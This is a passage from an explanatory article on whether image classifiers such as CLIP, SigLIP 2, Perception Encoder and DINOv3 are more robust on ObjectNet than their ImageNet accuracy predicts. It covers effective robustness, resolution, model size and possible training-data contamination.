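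SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder lose more, at 9.4 and 8.0 points. If they were scored on ObjectNet with all 1,000 ImageNet classes as possible answers, that would explain some of the difference.

### Is this better than ImageNet accuracy predicts?

A model can score higher on ObjectNet simply because it is a better classifier overall. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed a way to account for this. They tested 204 ImageNet models and drew a trend line through the 78 that had only standard ImageNet training. The line predicts a model's accuracy on a second dataset from its ImageNet accuracy. Their measure, effective robustness, is the difference between the actual and the predicted score:

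effective robustness = accuracy on ObjectNet − accuracy predicted from ImageNet

A model on the line has an effective robustness of zero, even if its gap is smaller than AlexNet's. For ObjectNet, the line accounted for 95% of the variation among the standard models. Taori and colleagues used only the matching ImageNet classes and allowed only those classes as answers, so their comparison is fairer than those in the tables above.

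The line is straight only on a logit scale, which replaces an accuracy p with ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). The scale stretches differences near 0% and 100%, so a rise from 90% to 95% covers the same distance as a rise from 50% to 68% (own calculation).

A rough version of the line can be drawn through the scores that Taesiri and colleagues report for AlexNet and ResNet-50:

logit(ObjectNet) ≈ 1.38 × logit(ImageNet) − 2.14

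It predicts the scores of VGG-16 and ResNet-18 to within about a point, but its prediction for ViT-B/32 is 5 points too high. The table applies it to newer models (own calculations). EfficientNet-L2 is a large network also trained on 300 million unlabelled pictures from Google. DINOv2 is the predecessor of DINOv3.

| Model | ImageNet | Predicted ObjectNet | Actual ObjectNet | Difference in points |
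|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-L2 | 88.3% | 66% | 68.5% | +3 |
| DINOv2, ImageNet classifier | 87.3% | 63% | 66.4% | +4 |
| CLIP, ImageNet classifier | 85.4% | 57% | 66.2% | +9 |
| Perception Encoder, ImageNet classifier | 89.3% | 69% | 80.2% | +11 |
| DINOv3, ImageNet classifier | 88.4% | 66% | 79.0% | +13 |
| Perception Encoder, class names | 85.4% | 57% | 88.2% | +31 |
| CLIP, class names | 76.2% | 37% | 72.3% | +35 |

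These predictions are uncertain because the line is based on only two networks, with ImageNet accuracies of 56% and 76%, and most of the newer models are well above that range. The predictions also use accuracy on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Still, ordinary progress on ImageNet would explain most of the improvement in EfficientNet-L2 and DINOv2, whose gaps are about 20 points, half the original size, but not the results of CLIP, Perception Encoder or DINOv3.

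The advantage of 31 to 35 points with class names is partly an artefact. Faulty labels in ImageNet lower CLIP's score on it, which lowers the ObjectNet accuracy predicted from that score. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) describes a related objection. Another team predicted accuracy from both ImageNet and YFCC-15M, a collection of captioned photographs from Flickr, and found that none of the models it tested, including CLIP, was significantly more robust than the others. So CLIP's ObjectNet accuracy is surprising only if models are judged by ImageNet alone.

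### Captions or more varied pictures?

Unlike earlier networks, CLIP learns from captions, and it was also trained on a much wider range of pictures. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) separates these two factors by comparing CLIP-style models trained on captioned ImageNet photographs with ordinary classifiers trained on the same photographs. The models were tested on five other datasets, including ObjectNet, and on most of them both kinds of model roughly followed the same trend line. Neither came close to the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP, so captions alone don't produce it.

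DINOv3, which was trained without captions, also supports this. With an ImageNet classifier, it does about as well on ObjectNet as SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder. It beats DINOv2 by 12.6 points on ObjectNet but by only 1.1 on ImageNet. DINOv3 is much larger than DINOv2, but size can't fully explain the improvement, because Web-DINO, which also has 7 billion parameters and was trained without captions, scores only 69.7% on ObjectNet.

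More pictures of the same kind don't seem to help close the gap. Taori and colleagues trained networks on between 1/32 of ImageNet and the whole set. Accuracy rose with more data, but the networks stayed on the trend line for ImageNetV2, the newer test set that imitates ImageNet. Even a network trained on 300 million Google pictures showed no benefit. In 2020, the team concluded that training on 1,000 times more data was still "far from closing the accuracy gaps". That conclusion no longer holds for the models of 2025, at least on ObjectNet.

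Fine-tuning the largest Perception Encoder model on 22 million captioned videos raised its ObjectNet accuracy from 87.1% to 88.2%, but its ImageNet accuracy by only 0.2 points. Videos often show objects from changing angles and in people's hands, which may be why the gain was larger on ObjectNet. The captions could also be responsible, since Bolya and colleagues used software to generate new ones for this fine-tuning.

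When Bolya and colleagues trained a smaller model with heavy random cropping, changes in brightness and colour, and mirror images, its ObjectNet accuracy also rose, by 2.4 points. Its average accuracy over six test sets, including ObjectNet and ImageNet, rose by only 0.7 points.

### Resolution and model size

Tschannen and colleagues tested the same sizes of SigLIP 2 at several resolutions, so we can compare the effect of more pixels with that of a larger network. The table shows zero-shot accuracy.

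| SigLIP 2 version | Parameters | ImageNet, 256 pixels | ObjectNet, 256 pixels | ImageNet, 512 pixels | ObjectNet, 512 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B/16 | 86 million | 79.1% | 74.5% | 81.2% | 77.8% |
| L/16 | 303 million | 82.5% | 83.0% | 83.5% | 84.6% |
| So/16 | 400 million | 83.4% | 84.8% | 84.3% | 86.2% |
| g/16 | 1 billion | 84.5% | 87.1% | – | – |

Doubling the input width adds 1.4 to 3.3 points on ObjectNet and 0.9 to 2.1 on ImageNet, so the gap changes by only about 1 point. Going from the smallest to the largest version at 256 pixels adds 12.6 points on ObjectNet and 5.4 on ImageNet (own calculations).

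Results from other models confirm that high resolution isn't essential. LiT-22B scores 87.6% on ObjectNet with 224-pixel inputs, while CoCa scores 82.7% with 576-pixel inputs. But LiT-22B is more than 20 times as large as CoCa, so this comparison also reflects model size.

### Which corrections have the models absorbed?

Models trained on web-scale data now gain little from corrections for cropping and object size. SigLIP 2's standard versions are trained on whole images squeezed into a square without cropping. At 256 pixels, the mug that fills 5% of a phone photo covers the same area as a square about 57 pixels wide (own calculation), and the largest version still classifies 87% of ObjectNet photographs correctly. Enlarging the middle of each photograph also no longer improves CLIP's accuracy.

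It is harder to say how much of the improvement comes from better handling of framing. Cropping to boxes around the objects raised accuracy by about 4 to 15 points for networks that had not learned to cope with poor framing. With an ImageNet classifier, the newer models beat the rough trend line by 9 to 13 points, so better handling of framing could in principle account for the whole gain. With class names, they beat it by at least 31 points, which is too much for framing alone to explain, but part of that gain reflects ImageNet's labels.

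Using ObjectNet's own class names removes the label mapping from the test. The tester can offer "French press" as an answer, so the model doesn't have to learn that "espresso maker" should stand for a French press. The 2.3 points that CLIP gains from these names would therefore reflect a correction to the test rather than better recognition.

Unlike corrections for cropping, object size or label mapping, more varied training pictures can teach a model about upside-down chairs, empty plates and unusual examples of a class, as well as small objects. If they help with odd poses and unfamiliar rooms, they remedy the weakness that Barbu and colleagues described. No experiment here separates these effects. Doing so would require comparing models trained on similar numbers of web pictures, with and without small or oddly placed objects.

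### Could ObjectNet be in the training data?

The original CLIP scored 72.3% on ObjectNet and had a gap of only 4 points. OpenAI collected CLIP's training pictures before the ObjectNet photographs existed, so the model can't have seen them. Most of the progress can therefore be explained without assuming that test pictures were copied into the training data.

Dates are weaker evidence that later models did not train on ObjectNet images. SigLIP 2 was trained on 10 billion web images, and Perception Encoder on 5.4 billion image-text pairs. By 2025, ObjectNet had been online for more than five years, so copies may have ended up in such collections.

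A few copies of test pictures in the training data would probably make little difference. OpenAI checked 35 test sets for pictures that were also in CLIP's training data, and found a median overlap of 2.2%. These duplicates rarely changed overall accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points, and the largest estimated increase was 0.6. This may be because the text accompanying a duplicate often had nothing to do with the test question. But these results are for CLIP, and larger models may remember more of their training data.

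Developers can also adapt a model to ObjectNet without training on its pictures. Bolya and colleagues chose Perception Encoder's training methods while tracking its average score on six test sets, including ObjectNet. The 2.4-point gain from altered training pictures may therefore slightly overstate the gain on other household photographs.

The web is full of casual phone photographs of household objects that are similar to the test pictures but not copies of them. Learning from these photographs is a legitimate way to get better at recognising such objects, but it changes what a high score means. OpenAI's researchers wrote that CLIP does little to solve the underlying problem of brittle generalisation, and instead relies on training data so varied that almost nothing is unfamiliar. Their example was handwritten digits, which were almost absent from CLIP's training pictures. CLIP recognised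 only 88% of them, fewer than a simple statistical classifier that worked directly on the pixels.
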